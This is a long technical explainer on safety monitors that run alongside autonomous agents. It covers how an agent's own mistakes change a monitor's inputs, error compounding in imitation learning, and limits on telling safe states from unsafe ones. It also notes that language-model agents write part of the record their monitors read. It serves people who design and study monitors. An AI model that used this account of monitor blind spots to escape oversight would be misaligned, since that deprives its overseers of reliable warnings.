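# Safety monitoring when an agent's own mistakes change what the monitor sees

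## How an agent's mistakes reach its safety monitor

A safety monitor runs alongside an autonomous system, checks whether the situation or the next action is safe, and raises an alarm or intervenes when it is not. The task agent, which is the system doing the job, may be a hand-written controller, a learned program that steers a car or a robot arm, or a language model that edits files and runs commands. Engineers add monitors because they cannot foresee every condition in which a learned component will fail. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) consider provable safety guarantees for autonomous systems almost out of reach without restrictive assumptions. They treat monitoring during operation as a core part of keeping a robot competent in conditions that its training did not cover.

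An agent and its monitor operate in the same environment and often use the same sensors. The agent's actions change the environment, and so change the readings the monitor uses for its next decision. A mistake by the agent may therefore create danger, and it also alters the evidence the monitor needs to recognise that danger. This happens through error, without the agent trying to hide anything.

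### The loop and its notation

The state x describes the world at a given moment, including the agent's own body. For a delivery robot, x includes its position and speed and the location of every wall, kerb and pedestrian around it. For a language model working on a company's servers, x includes the file contents, running programs and permissions. No component has direct access to x. Sensors or logs turn the state into an observation, y = g(x), and all later components work from y.

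The task agent follows a policy π, a rule that maps an observation y to an action a = π(y). The action moves the world from state x to state x′ = f(x, a), which yields a new observation, and the cycle repeats. The monitor m reads the same observations and outputs m(y), which is either an alarm or silence. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) builds a small version of this loop, in which a planner steers a ball through a maze past a block. Motion sensors give the ball's position and speed, but a monitor can react to the block only through the camera image.

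The form m(y) is shorthand, since many monitors use more than one observation. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) defines a monitor as a function from a whole sequence of observations to a risk between 0 and 1. The robot monitor in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) takes the history of observed states and sampled actions and returns "ok" or "failure" at each step. Neither monitor receives the full state of the world. If a safe state and an unsafe state produce the same observations, the monitor gives the same output for both, so even the ideal monitor in *Learning Robust Markov Models* can misjudge the risk.

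In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) write ρ_π for the distribution of states that an agent visits when it follows π. This distribution gives the probability of finding the system in each state, averaged over the time steps of a run. The monitor's inputs are states drawn from ρ_π and passed through g, so its error rates depend on which states this particular agent reaches. Changing π can therefore change those rates even if m, g and f stay the same.

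Spencer and colleagues illustrate the feedback with a car that learns to drive by imitating a person. In the recordings, the driver's previous action almost always predicts the current one, so the learned policy comes to rely on it. If the car then brakes once by mistake, the brake becomes part of the next input, the policy predicts another brake, and the car ends up stopped where the human driver would have kept going. Spencer and colleagues focus on how the policy's errors can compound, but their argument also applies to a monitor that engineers tuned on the same recordings, because the stopped car is as unfamiliar to the monitor as to the policy. Sinha and colleagues point out more generally that shifts a robot itself influences may affect any learned model in its software.

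### Three reasons why observations change

A monitor can receive unfamiliar observations because the world has changed. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision system trained on daytime images. A sensor may also have failed, perhaps because of a dirty lens or a loose cable, so that the same state x now gives a different observation y. Or the agent's own actions may have led it somewhere new, although the world's rules and the sensors have not changed. This section covers only the last case, policy-induced shift, which is a change in the distribution of situations and observations caused by the agent's own actions.

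This can happen to the drone too. Suppose it collects data under a slow, cautious policy and uses the data to model how other aircraft and people respond to it. If it later relies on those models to fly aggressively, it enters encounters that were not in the data, and its predictions become dangerously wrong. Checking the cameras and the weather would not reveal the problem.

Researchers use the word "shift" differently. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split one step of interaction into five parts: the starting state, the observation mechanism, the implementation of the policy, the dynamics of the world and the reward. They use "distributional shift" only when at least one of the mechanisms behind these parts changes. An obstacle that moves one cell per step under a fixed rule causes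 no shift, though every step looks different. A shift occurs if the rule changes to two cells per step. They also exclude new states that an agent reaches only because learning has changed its policy. Spencer and colleagues, by contrast, call the gap between the expert's states and the learner's a covariate shift. The narrower definition is useful for testing robustness, but a monitor receives the unfamiliar input whichever definition is used.

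Observations alone may not reveal which cause is responsible. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has a truthful camera. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera is mirrored. The camera shows the agent starting on the left with probability 0.7 in both cases, so the change can become visible only when the agent moves and its movements appear mirrored. The causes can also occur together, as when a robot clips a kerb and knocks its own camera askew.

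Policy-induced shift affects a monitor in two ways. The monitor's data may come from a different policy, such as a human driver or last month's version of the agent. Or the policy and ρ_π may be unchanged, but the states that follow a mistake make up so little of ρ_π that the test data hardly contain them. The second case is easy to overlook because comparing overall averages between testing and use would show no difference.

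### Alarms, misses and the fallback

A monitor can raise a false alarm, which is an alarm in a safe situation, or miss, which is staying silent in an unsafe one. Published rates for these errors need a unit, such as a single moment or a whole run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts over whole sequences. Its false alarm risk is the probability of at least one alarm during a safe sequence, and its missed detection risk is the probability of no alarm during an unsafe one. Agia and colleagues also count by the run. A low false alarm rate per moment can mean a high rate per run. If a monitor raised a false alarm in 5% of safe moments, and its errors were independent from one moment to the next, only about 36% of safe runs of twenty moments would pass without an alarm.

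Most monitors compute a score and compare it with a threshold, and the choice of threshold trades missed hazards against false alarms. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot systems, cautions that an alarm is not necessarily false when a robot brakes and no collision follows, since braking may have prevented the collision. The survey also recommends that evaluations include the warning time and the cost of intervening, alongside the two error rates.

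After an alarm, a fallback action or controller takes over. In the maze of Mootz and colleagues, the ball brakes. In the robot-arm experiment of *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), the motion command drops to zero and brakes lock the joints. This stop reduced the share of faulty runs that left the safe region from 46% (83 of 180) to about 11%. It had little effect on task completion, because few of the faulty runs would have completed the task anyway, but intervening can reduce completion much more in other settings. The maze planner reached 72% of the reachable goals on its own, but only 39% with one of the filters that Mootz and colleagues tested, because that filter refused so many safe actions. Stopping can also be dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of robots that are balancing or bearing a load when they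 are halted.

After a miss, no fallback starts, however good it is.

### What silence is worth

False assurance occurs when a monitor reports safety, or stays silent, while the situation is unsafe. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) construct a case of total false assurance, in which the system's internal model makes no detectable error and its safety signals always indicate safety while the physical state moves arbitrarily far into danger.

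The problem is usually a matter of degree. In these cases, an operator who hears no alarm needs to know the probability that the situation is unsafe given the silence. The miss rate is the reverse, the probability of silence when the situation is unsafe. The probability the operator needs also depends on how often the agent gets into danger.

In an invented example, a delivery robot carries parcels through a building, and its monitor raises an alarm when the front camera shows an obstacle too close ahead. The robot misjudges a turn and stops a few centimetres from a blank wall. The wall fills the image with an even grey, without edges or texture, so the monitor doesn't recognise it as an obstacle and raises no alarm. The robot will hit the wall the next time it moves forward.

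In testing, 1% of states were unsafe. The monitor was silent in 2% of the unsafe states and in 95% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 states, 100 were unsafe and 2 of those passed in silence; 9,900 were safe and 9,405 of those passed in silence. The chance of danger behind a silence was

2 / (2 + 9,405) ≈ 0.02%.

In the states that follow a misjudged turn, 20% are unsafe, and the monitor is silent in 60% of those. For safe states its behaviour is the same as before. Out of 10,000 such states, 2,000 are unsafe and 1,200 of them pass in silence, as do 7,600 of the 8,000 safe ones:

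1,200 / (1,200 + 7,600) ≈ 14%.

This rise occurs because there are more unsafe states and because a larger share of them look safe. Changing one factor at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Situation | Unsafe states | Silent when unsafe | Chance of danger behind silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 1% | 2% | 0.02% |
| More unsafe states only | 20% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Unsafe states look safe only | 1% | 60% | 0.6% |
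| After the mistake | 20% | 60% | 14% |

Either change alone leaves the risk below one percent. Together they do far more damage than their sum, because the two effects multiply. In terms of odds,

odds of danger given silence = (unsafe share / safe share) × (silence rate when unsafe / silence rate when safe).

The mistake multiplies the first factor by about 25, from 1/99 to 1/4, and the second by 30, from 0.02/0.95 to 0.60/0.95. The odds therefore grow by a factor of about 740.

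Medicine has long dealt with both effects. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that a negative test result is less reassuring when a disease is more common, even if the test performs as before. The second effect, called the spectrum effect, is that a test's detection rate varies with the kind of patient. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* attributes this variation to the severity of the disease and to other conditions that can hide it. According to Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, a test developed where a disease is common typically detects a smaller share of cases where it is rare. Detection therefore tends to be better where there is more disease, and the two effects partly offset each other. The robot's misjudged turn, by contrast, increases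 danger and worsens detection. Other mistakes don't necessarily do both. If a robot rolls into a road in front of a bus, its camera shows the danger plainly. Which kind of mistake a given agent makes should be measured.

Overall figures can hide the problem. The monitor's alarm rate only doubles after the mistake, from about 6% to 12% of states. If post-mistake states make up 1% of the robot's working time, they account for roughly 12 of every 14 misses, but the average chance of danger when the monitor is silent is still only 0.15%. A more capable agent won't necessarily solve this, because its remaining failures may be harder to catch. That would reduce monitor coverage, the share of the agent's hazards that the monitor detects and averts. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) found this kind of reduction in a simulated manipulation task.

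Anyone building or judging a monitor therefore starts with the agent, traces the states its mistakes lead to, and checks whether the monitor can tell the safe states from the unsafe ones. They then choose the monitor's inputs, set a rule for missing information, calibrate the monitor on those states, and test whether the alarm leaves the fallback enough time. Every change to the agent requires a new measurement. Language-model agents need separate treatment because they write part of the record that their monitors read.

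## Tracing the states that the agent's mistakes lead to

Many robots and driving systems learn by imitation. An expert, usually a person, performs the task, and a learning algorithm fits a policy that reproduces the expert's action in each recorded situation. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats this as an ordinary prediction problem and assumes that training examples and test cases come from the same source. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that this assumption fails for an agent that acts, because its actions determine its next inputs. In the earlier example of the car that kept braking, one error led to a state that the recordings barely covered, which made another error more likely.

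How much of a run the agent spends in such states depends on how its errors accumulate.

### From one mistake to many

Take a task of T steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one. Let ε be the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same states as the expert would be, so the probability that the first mistake comes at a given step is at most the error rate at that step. After that, assume the worst: every remaining step costs 1. There are at most T of them. The error rates over all steps add up to Tε, and each can cost at most T, so

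extra cost ≤ T × Tε = T²ε.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10. A policy that disagrees with the expert once in a thousand decisions on states the expert visits could make ten wrong decisions in every hundred once it is in control.

Some problems reach this limit. If all the error falls on the first step, an average of 0.001 over 100 steps means a 10% chance of a wrong first action. An agent that never recovers then gets all 100 steps wrong in a tenth of its runs. Errors spread evenly over the run do about half as much damage. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites a case of this kind, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous output, as language models also do. The formula in the paper gives about 4.7 mistakes for the same ε and T.

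The bound improves if ε measures the learner's errors on the states that the learner itself reaches. Suppose the expert takes over the last step of a run, then the last two, and so on until it controls the whole run. Each additional step handed over changes the total cost by at most u times the probability that the learner and expert disagree at that step, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Summing over the T steps gives a bound of uTε. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is 1 and the bound is 0.1. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 10. For a monitor, u matters because it measures how much a mistake can add to the total cost when a competent fallback takes over at once.

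Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to get a low error rate on the states the learner itself reaches. In each round, the current policy runs, the expert supplies the right action for every state it visited, and the next policy is trained on all the data collected so far. They tested it on a racing game whose track floats in space. With plain cloning, the kart kept falling off however many laps the expert drove, because the laps were all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, it stopped falling off. In a Super Mario game, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from a good distance and never demonstrated what to do right next to one.

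The figures of 10 and 0.1 use the same ε, but it is measured on different states. A policy that errs once in a thousand times on the expert's states may err far more often on the states it reaches itself. DAgger's guarantee assumes that some policy the learner could choose does well on all the collected states, and that an expert is available to label them. Both bounds leave out the error from having only a finite sample of data. They are upper limits, so they don't predict how a particular robot will perform.

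### When the expert's data are enough

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems by whether the learner could represent the expert's policy exactly and whether the expert ever visits the states that the learner will reach.

If the learner can represent the expert's policy, the problem is easy, because more data drive ε towards zero and leave no errors to compound. If it can't, and the expert never visits some of the learner's states, the problem is hard, and extra cost that grows with T² is unavoidable in the worst case unless the learner can consult the expert again. Between these is the "Goldilocks" regime, where the learner can't copy the expert perfectly but the expert visits every relevant state at least occasionally. Let C be the largest factor by which the learner visits any state more often than the expert does. The extra cost is at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. With u =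 1 and C = 20, the bound in the running example is 2. Once C reaches 100, the expert's rare visits no longer improve the bound.

On seven standard control benchmarks, Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning usually performed within the expert's own margin of error. They concluded that the benchmarks were too easy to show the compounding that engineers report from real vehicles. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) supports this conclusion. In its experiments, cloning errors grew strongly with task length and DAgger's grew less, whereas earlier experiments in which the learner could represent the expert had shown little growth. The paper suggests that the mismatch between learner and expert matters more here than a shortage of data.

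A monitor builder can use C as a warning even without knowing its exact value. If C is large, the expert's recordings used to tune the monitor contain few examples of situations that the agent will often produce, and if C is infinite, they contain none.

### Steering angles and other continuous actions

The T²ε argument counts an action as right only if it equals the expert's. That makes sense for a choice between "brake" and "accelerate", but a learned steering angle will almost never match a human's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can come arbitrarily close to a continuous function and still be wrong every time by this count, which makes ε = 1 and the bound uninformative.

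They then measure distance from the expert's action instead, and the result is worse. They consider systems that are exponentially stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast, both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. Even for these systems, they construct problems on which the error of every smooth, deterministic imitator in use over T steps grows at least in proportion to 1.05^T times the achievable training error, up to a ceiling. For 100 steps, 1.05^T is about 130.

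This seems paradoxical, since small errors should die out in a stable system. The construction uses two possible worlds, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The recordings don't contain enough information to tell the worlds apart. The imitator has to act like one of the experts, and in one of the worlds its small errors compound. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands caused larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy, because the errors didn't accumulate.

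The result has several exceptions. Compounding stays limited if the expert's demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states, or if the learned policy happens to stabilise the real system. Policies with more complicated randomness, or that commit to several actions at a time, can also avoid the compounding in the constructed example. However, if the system is unstable when left alone, worst-case compounding is exponential for any method that learns only from recordings.

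### What recent measurements add

Robot policies now commonly predict a "chunk" of several actions and carry out some or all of them before taking a new observation. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) notes that engineers often justify this as a way to limit compounding errors, since a policy that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to react to its own errors. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, give a worst case for smooth systems. Suppose the robot is a distance d off course. A policy that reacts to its current position may choose an action that is also wrong by d, so the next deviation can be 2d, and over T steps the error can grow by a factor of 2^T. A policy that acts for k steps on one old observation adds only d at each step, so the deviation reaches (k + 1)d at the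 end of the chunk. Over 20 steps, the error can grow by a factor of about a million in the first case and 11² = 121 with chunks of ten. For robots that receive target positions as commands, an action largely overwrites the earlier deviation, and the worst case falls to roughly T².

In experiments by Lazzati and colleagues on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, policies that chose one action at a time succeeded in 68.9% of runs, while chunked policies, which choose several actions at once, succeeded in 89.2%. Policies that chose single actions from an older observation reached 94.0%, so making fewer decisions can't be the main reason for the gain. They also found that chunking helps a policy copy human pauses and average over several predictions, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of compounding errors.

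In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) measured how the effects of an error develop in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. Goyal disturbed one action by about as much as the trained policy typically errs, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and compared the path with an undisturbed run. A state counted as unstable if the fitted growth at least doubled the gap between the two paths over the measurement window. In demonstrations of a lifting task, 69.7% of states were unstable over 8 steps but only 21.1% over 24, as the gap grew quickly and then levelled off. The gap did not clearly shrink for any of those states over either window, and it seldom did in any task even when the policy could react at every step.

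These results come from simulations in one preprint, and each test used a single disturbance, so they can't show whether repeated errors add up. They do suggest that errors in ordinary manipulation don't typically grow exponentially. This is only partly reassuring for safety, because an error that stops growing can still cause harm. A robot that ends up ten centimetres out of place is harmless in an open hall but may not be next to a staircase.

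The low-level controller that carries out the policy's commands matters too. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) analyzes position-controlled robots mathematically and finds that stiff, lightly damped controllers have the loosest bounds on failure and soft, heavily damped ones the tightest. Comparing two systems by their prediction error on held-out recordings can therefore rank them wrongly. *Physical AI* makes the broader point that low imitation error doesn't guarantee success once the robot is acting.

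### Following the delivery robot

Neither ε nor any general bound shows which states a given agent will reach, so someone has to trace them. The search starts from poorly represented states, which are rare in the training data or have important features missing from the representation, the internal numerical summary that a learned encoder makes of an observation.

The first places to check are those where the expert's skill kept mistakes out of the data, such as the spot right in front of an obstacle in the Mario game, and those where the expert changes behaviour. Lazzati and colleagues describe a robot that must open a drawer. The human demonstrators paused at the handle before pulling, but a policy whose only input is the current image has no record of how long it has waited. The policy's prediction error jumped during the pause, and in use it left the demonstrated path there. Held-out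 demonstrations reveal such a jump, but not problems in places where the expert never went.

The builder records what the agent does in each such state. Agia and colleagues distinguish erratic failures, in which a robot's successive plans contradict each other, from failures in which it consistently carries out the wrong plan or stalls. A detector that looks for contradictions can catch erratic failures but misses the other kind, and their combined monitor detected 18% more failures than either of its two detectors alone. An unfamiliar state may also be harmless, so unfamiliarity alone isn't enough reason to list a state as a hazard.

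The builder then runs the system from that state with the real policy and controller settings. Goyal's measurements are a reason to try runs of different lengths, since a short run catches the initial growth and a longer one shows where the system settles. At the end of each run, the builder records the true state and, separately, the exact input the monitor will receive after any cropping, compression or delay.

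For the invented delivery robot with its front camera, the result might look like this.

| Agent's error | Next state | What the agent does there | What the monitor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudges a turn | A few centimetres from a blank wall | Moves forward | An even grey image |
| Takes a glass door for an open doorway | Just in front of the glass | Keeps driving | A sharp image of the empty hall behind the door |
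| Clips a door frame | In the corridor, with its camera tilted upwards | Carries on | Upper walls and ceiling, no floor |
| Brakes for a shadow at a crossing | Stationary, with a trolley approaching from the side | Keeps braking | A clear view ahead, no trolley |
| Pulls out too close to a person | Half a metre behind the person | Keeps driving | A large, sharp image of the person |

The person fills the image, so this monitor has a good chance of raising an alarm. The trolley never enters the image, so adjusting the alarm threshold won't help the monitor detect it. The tilted camera will keep distorting the monitor's input long after the collision that tilted it. A list of collisions sorted by cause would hide these differences, because all five errors would be listed as bad driving.

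### Where to look for such states

The most direct method is to run the agent many times, in a simulator or under supervision, and record what happens. These runs, called rollouts, show the agent's own mistakes in roughly the proportions in which it makes them, but they can miss rare ones. If a mistake occurs in one run in a thousand, 500 rollouts have a 61% chance of missing it. Rollouts can also fill up with copies of one situation. Ross and colleagues suspected that their early rounds collected too many frames of Mario stuck in the same place, and got slightly better results when the expert took over some of the time. If the rollouts come from a simulator, the simulated camera may not reproduce a detail that matters, such as a reflection in a glass door.

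Testers can inject errors instead of waiting for rare mistakes. The tester places the system in a chosen state, makes the agent take a wrong action, and watches what follows, as Goyal did. This can be repeated as often as needed, and can produce outcomes too dangerous to wait for on a real robot. But the tester chooses the error, which may not resemble the agent's own mistakes. Goyal's was a random nudge to a single movement, whereas a robot that mistakes glass for an open doorway repeats the mistake at every step until it hits the door. Agia and colleagues stress that many failures arise from such errors, which are correlated over time. Injection also doesn't measure how often the agent would have made the mistake by itself.

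Deployment logs contain mistakes made around real people and recorded by real sensors. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) traces the successes and failures in them back to the training demonstrations that most influenced them, which can show where the data contributed to the agent's mistakes. But logs only describe the agent that was running at the time, and they don't show where a mistake would have led once a person or a fallback steps in. They are also biased towards problems that somebody noticed. If a robot stands too close to a wall, raises no alarm and then happens to turn away, nothing in the log marks the moment as a near miss.

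It therefore makes sense to take error types from the logs, inject them in many places, and use rollouts to estimate how common they are. The true state has to come from a source other than the monitor's inputs, such as a simulator, a floor plan or an extra sensor fitted for testing. Otherwise the record of the robot at the wall will be a series of grey images, with no sign of the wall.

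## Checking that the monitor can tell safe from unsafe

After tracing the states that the agent's mistakes lead to, the builder checks whether the monitor's input differs between the safe and unsafe ones. It may not differ when the delivery robot faces a blank wall. The front camera can record the same even grey image from a large plain wall two metres away as from one a few centimetres away, but moving forward causes a collision only at the near wall.

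### When safe and unsafe states look the same

The monitor's output depends only on the observation y, so the monitor must be wrong about one of the two walls. If it doesn't raise an alarm, it misses the near wall, but if it does, it also stops the robot that had two metres to spare. More training data or a larger network won't help, because neither adds information to y.

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) states this as an exact condition. A monitor that always gives the right answer exists if and only if any two histories that produce the same observations also require the same answer. The paper is about software agents, but the reasoning applies to any monitor. The wall illustrates the "only if" part. For the "if" part, the monitor can be a table that pairs each possible sequence of observations with the one answer that all histories producing it require. This proves only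 that such a monitor exists, and building one may still be very hard.

The condition depends on everything that happens to the data before they reach the monitor. For example, a rule might accept an approval only if it came within the last six observations. Ferrando points out that filtering out routine diagnostic messages can make an old approval appear more recent, because the monitor counts only the messages that remain. An engineer who changes the filtering therefore has to check the condition again.

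In practice, the inputs from two states usually overlap without being identical. Sensor noise makes any two images of a wall differ a little, and the robot's own shadow may darken the near one. Let δ measure how well the inputs distinguish the two states. It is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the two states in the probability of any event that the monitor could base its decision on. It runs from 0 for inputs with identical distributions to 1 for inputs that never overlap. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit that, for a monitor judging one proposed action, becomes

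miss rate + false alarm rate + δ ≥ 1.

In the safe state, the monitor permits the action with probability 1 minus the false alarm rate. In the unsafe state, it permits the action with probability equal to the miss rate, which can be lower by at most δ. If δ is 0.3, a monitor that misses the unsafe state at most 5% of the time must raise a false alarm in the safe state at least 65% of the time. If δ is 0, no monitor does better than chance.

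Watching for longer can help when noise is the problem. For sensors that respond linearly to the state, with Gaussian noise, Wan and colleagues derive an upper limit on δ that grows with the square root of the number of observations. If the sensors don't respond at all to the difference between the safe and unsafe states, δ stays at zero however long the monitor watches and whatever test movements the robot makes. The system can still be safe if it keeps to actions that are safe in both states, such as backing away from the grey surface, or if its designers show in advance that it never reaches the unsafe state.

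Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, applies the same argument to whole sequences of measurements in a mobile phone network, where a monitor can transfer control from a learned controller to a verified fallback. If a safe and an unsafe course of events produce identical measurements throughout, every monitor that reads those measurements must either interrupt the safe one or miss the unsafe one, even with a perfect model of the network and unlimited computing power. Al-Eryani studies deliberately corrupted measurements, but this step holds whatever made the sequences identical. Al-Eryani also shows that the monitor only needs to determine which side of the safety boundary the network is on, not its full state. Two states can therefore look the same without harm if both are safe or both are unsafe.

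### What the sensor missed and what the encoder dropped

Many monitors for learned systems use a representation of the observation, also called a latent, instead of the observation itself. An encoder E computes this latent as z = E(y) = E(g(x)), so a difference between two states can be lost in the sensor g or in the encoder E.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues prove that states with the same observation always share a latent, so an encoder can merge more states but can't separate those the sensor has already merged. A second encoder that reads the same observation can recover information the first one discarded, but nothing computed from that observation can recover what the sensor never captured.

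The delivery robot illustrates both cases. The trolley approaching from the side is outside the camera's view, so no encoder of the current image can retain it. The glass door may leave a faint reflection or a strip of frame in the image. If the encoder drops the reflection, a different encoder could keep it because it is still in the image.

Encoders can drop such details even when their training goes well. A world model learns to predict the next representation from the current one and an action, and engineers often train its encoder to make that prediction accurate. Mootz and colleagues cite results showing that an encoder can meet this objective while discarding every unstable part of the system's motion, or while keeping only features that are irrelevant to control. A low training loss therefore doesn't show that the representation contains what a monitor needs.

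The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls it "state aliasing" when a system's internal state fails to distinguish different physical situations. The causes it lists include weak observations, lossy compression, and failure to integrate earlier observations correctly. If the trolley crossed the camera's view two seconds ago, the earlier images show it but the current one doesn't, so a monitor that keeps only the latest image loses that information.

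Information may also arrive later. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, describes an example in which an observer can't detect an error directly, but the system eventually enters either a recovery mode or a success mode, and the observer can tell which. A recovery signal reveals that an error has occurred, but the system may take arbitrarily long to enter either mode. The signal helps a safety monitor only if it comes while there is still time to act, such as before the robot in front of the glass hits the door.

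The builder can find where the difference between safe and unsafe is lost by taking pairs of safe and unsafe states from the trace and comparing their raw observations, then their latents. If the observations match, the monitor needs another sensor, another viewpoint or a longer history. If only the latents match, the builder has to change the encoder or have the monitor bypass it.

### An exact model that always reports safe

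A world model can be missing a feature without making prediction errors. The system that Mootz and colleagues construct in *Latent Safety Filters*, mentioned earlier as a case of total false assurance, makes none. Some monitors use large prediction errors as a warning because a missing feature can leave the model unable to predict some events, but that system would not trigger the warning.

Its state has two coordinates:

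x₁ changes at the rate u
x₂ changes at the rate b·x₁ − a·x₂

Here u is the controller's command, and a and b are constants. The encoder keeps only x₁, so z = x₁. The true safety of the state is h = 1 − x₁ − ℓ·x₂, where ℓ is a positive constant. The state is safe when h is at least zero.

Now suppose a is negative, so that x₂ grows by itself, and the controller always sends u = 0. Two runs start with x₁ = 0. In the first, x₂ also starts at 0, so nothing moves and h stays at 1. In the second, x₂ starts slightly above 0 and grows exponentially. With a = −1 per second, ℓ = 0.5 and a starting value of 0.1, this run becomes unsafe after about 3 seconds, and after 10 seconds h is about −1,100.

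The latent is 0 throughout both runs. A latent model that predicts "z changes at the rate u" therefore has zero prediction error, and a latent safety signal of 1 − z stays at 1. Because the two runs produce the same latents and the same commands, any monitor that computes its output from these histories must give the same output for both, even with added memory, a check for surprising predictions or a different alarm threshold.

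Mootz and colleagues also show the effect in a standard control problem, in which a cart balances a pole by moving along a track that extends 2 metres to each side of the centre. Their encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular speed but drops the cart's position and speed. Without friction, the pole's motion doesn't depend on where the cart is. In one run, the cart started at rest in the centre. In the other, it started 1.5 metres from the centre, moving at 0.5 metres per second. The latents and prediction errors were identical in both runs, but the first cart left the track after 9.0 seconds and the second left at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds.

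### When a latent certificate can be trusted

The failure in the two-coordinate system requires three conditions: x₂ never affects the latent, it grows by itself, and true safety falls without limit as it grows. If x₂ does affect x₁, so that x₁ changes at the rate u + c·x₂, a monitor can work out x₂ by subtracting u from the rate at which z changes and dividing by c. This estimate is fragile when c is small. With c = 0.01, any error in the measured rate produces an error 100 times larger in x₂.

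If x₂ stays hidden and unstable but can reduce safety by at most ℓ, the designer can assume the full loss and keep z below 1 − ℓ. If a is positive and x₁ is bounded, x₂ settles within a bounded range, which also limits how much loss of safety any one latent can hide.

In control theory, a system is detectable if every part of its state that can't be inferred from the outputs dies away by itself. Mootz and colleagues need only a weaker property, safety-detectability, which allows hidden parts that don't die away if safety doesn't depend on them. For linear systems, an engineer can check this before training a policy by finding the state directions that never influence the latent, picking out those that grow, and testing whether the safety function changes along any of them.

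A certificate computed on the latent carries over to the physical system with a finite margin if every part of the state hidden from the latent decays, but if any hidden part grows, no continuous function of the latent can certify safety. The theorem assumes that the part of the state visible in the latent stays bounded and that no hidden part sits exactly on the border between growth and decay. The drifting cart is on that border, so Mootz and colleagues treat it with a direct argument.

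The designer computes a safety signal φ(z) from the latent z. This signal is a barrier function, which means that the controller must not let it fall faster than α·φ, so its decline slows as it approaches zero. Error in the latent model weakens this protection, and φ can fall as low as −Lγ/α, where γ is the largest mismatch between the latent's true and predicted motion and L is the steepest rate at which φ changes with z.

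The other part covers what the encoder discarded. Many physical states can share one latent z. Choose one of them as a reference, and let D(z) be the furthest that true safety drops below the reference among the reachable states with that latent. Mootz and colleagues call D(z) the fiber defect. If φ(z) doesn't overstate safety at the reference, then

h ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + largest D).

This lower limit can be negative, so it doesn't guarantee safety by itself. The designer has to build both parts of the margin into the barrier and check that the controller can still enforce it.

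In a stable version of the same system, Mootz and colleagues hold z at 0.5 with an exact latent model, so the signal φ = 1 − z stays at 0.5. They set ℓ = 0.5 and b = 1, and x₂ starts anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8. With a = 0.8, x₂ never exceeds 0.8, the defect is 0.4, and true safety is at least 0.1. With a = 0.5, x₂ can approach 1 and the worst-case safety falls to zero. With a = 0.25, x₂ approaches 2 and true safety approaches −0.5, although the hidden coordinate is still stable and the signal remains 0.5. Detectability keeps the margin finite, but the margin may be larger than the whole range of the safety signal.

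They then trained 30 pairs of small neural encoders for the cart and pole. In each pair, one encoder's training also required the cart's position to be recoverable from the latent. The encoders with this requirement had, if anything, a larger average model error than the plain ones (1.29 against 0.96), but their median estimated defect was smaller (0.032 against 0.803). With both margins subtracted, the estimated bound left a region with h ≥ 0 for 29 of the 30 encoders with the requirement and for none of the 29 plain encoders compared. The comparison excluded one plain encoder whose cart had left the track.

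The other 59 kept the cart on the track, so the experiment compares what an engineer could guarantee and doesn't show that the plain encoders behaved worse. The encoders also took the true physical state as input, which a camera-based robot doesn't have. Mootz and colleagues computed the estimates from samples and offer them as a diagnosis, not a certificate.

### Wax, rice and two kinds of gap

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied the problem on a real robot arm and distinguished two gaps. In an estimation gap, the observations aren't enough to determine whether the system is currently violating a safety limit. In a prediction gap, a violation is visible once it happens but can't be reliably predicted from earlier observations.

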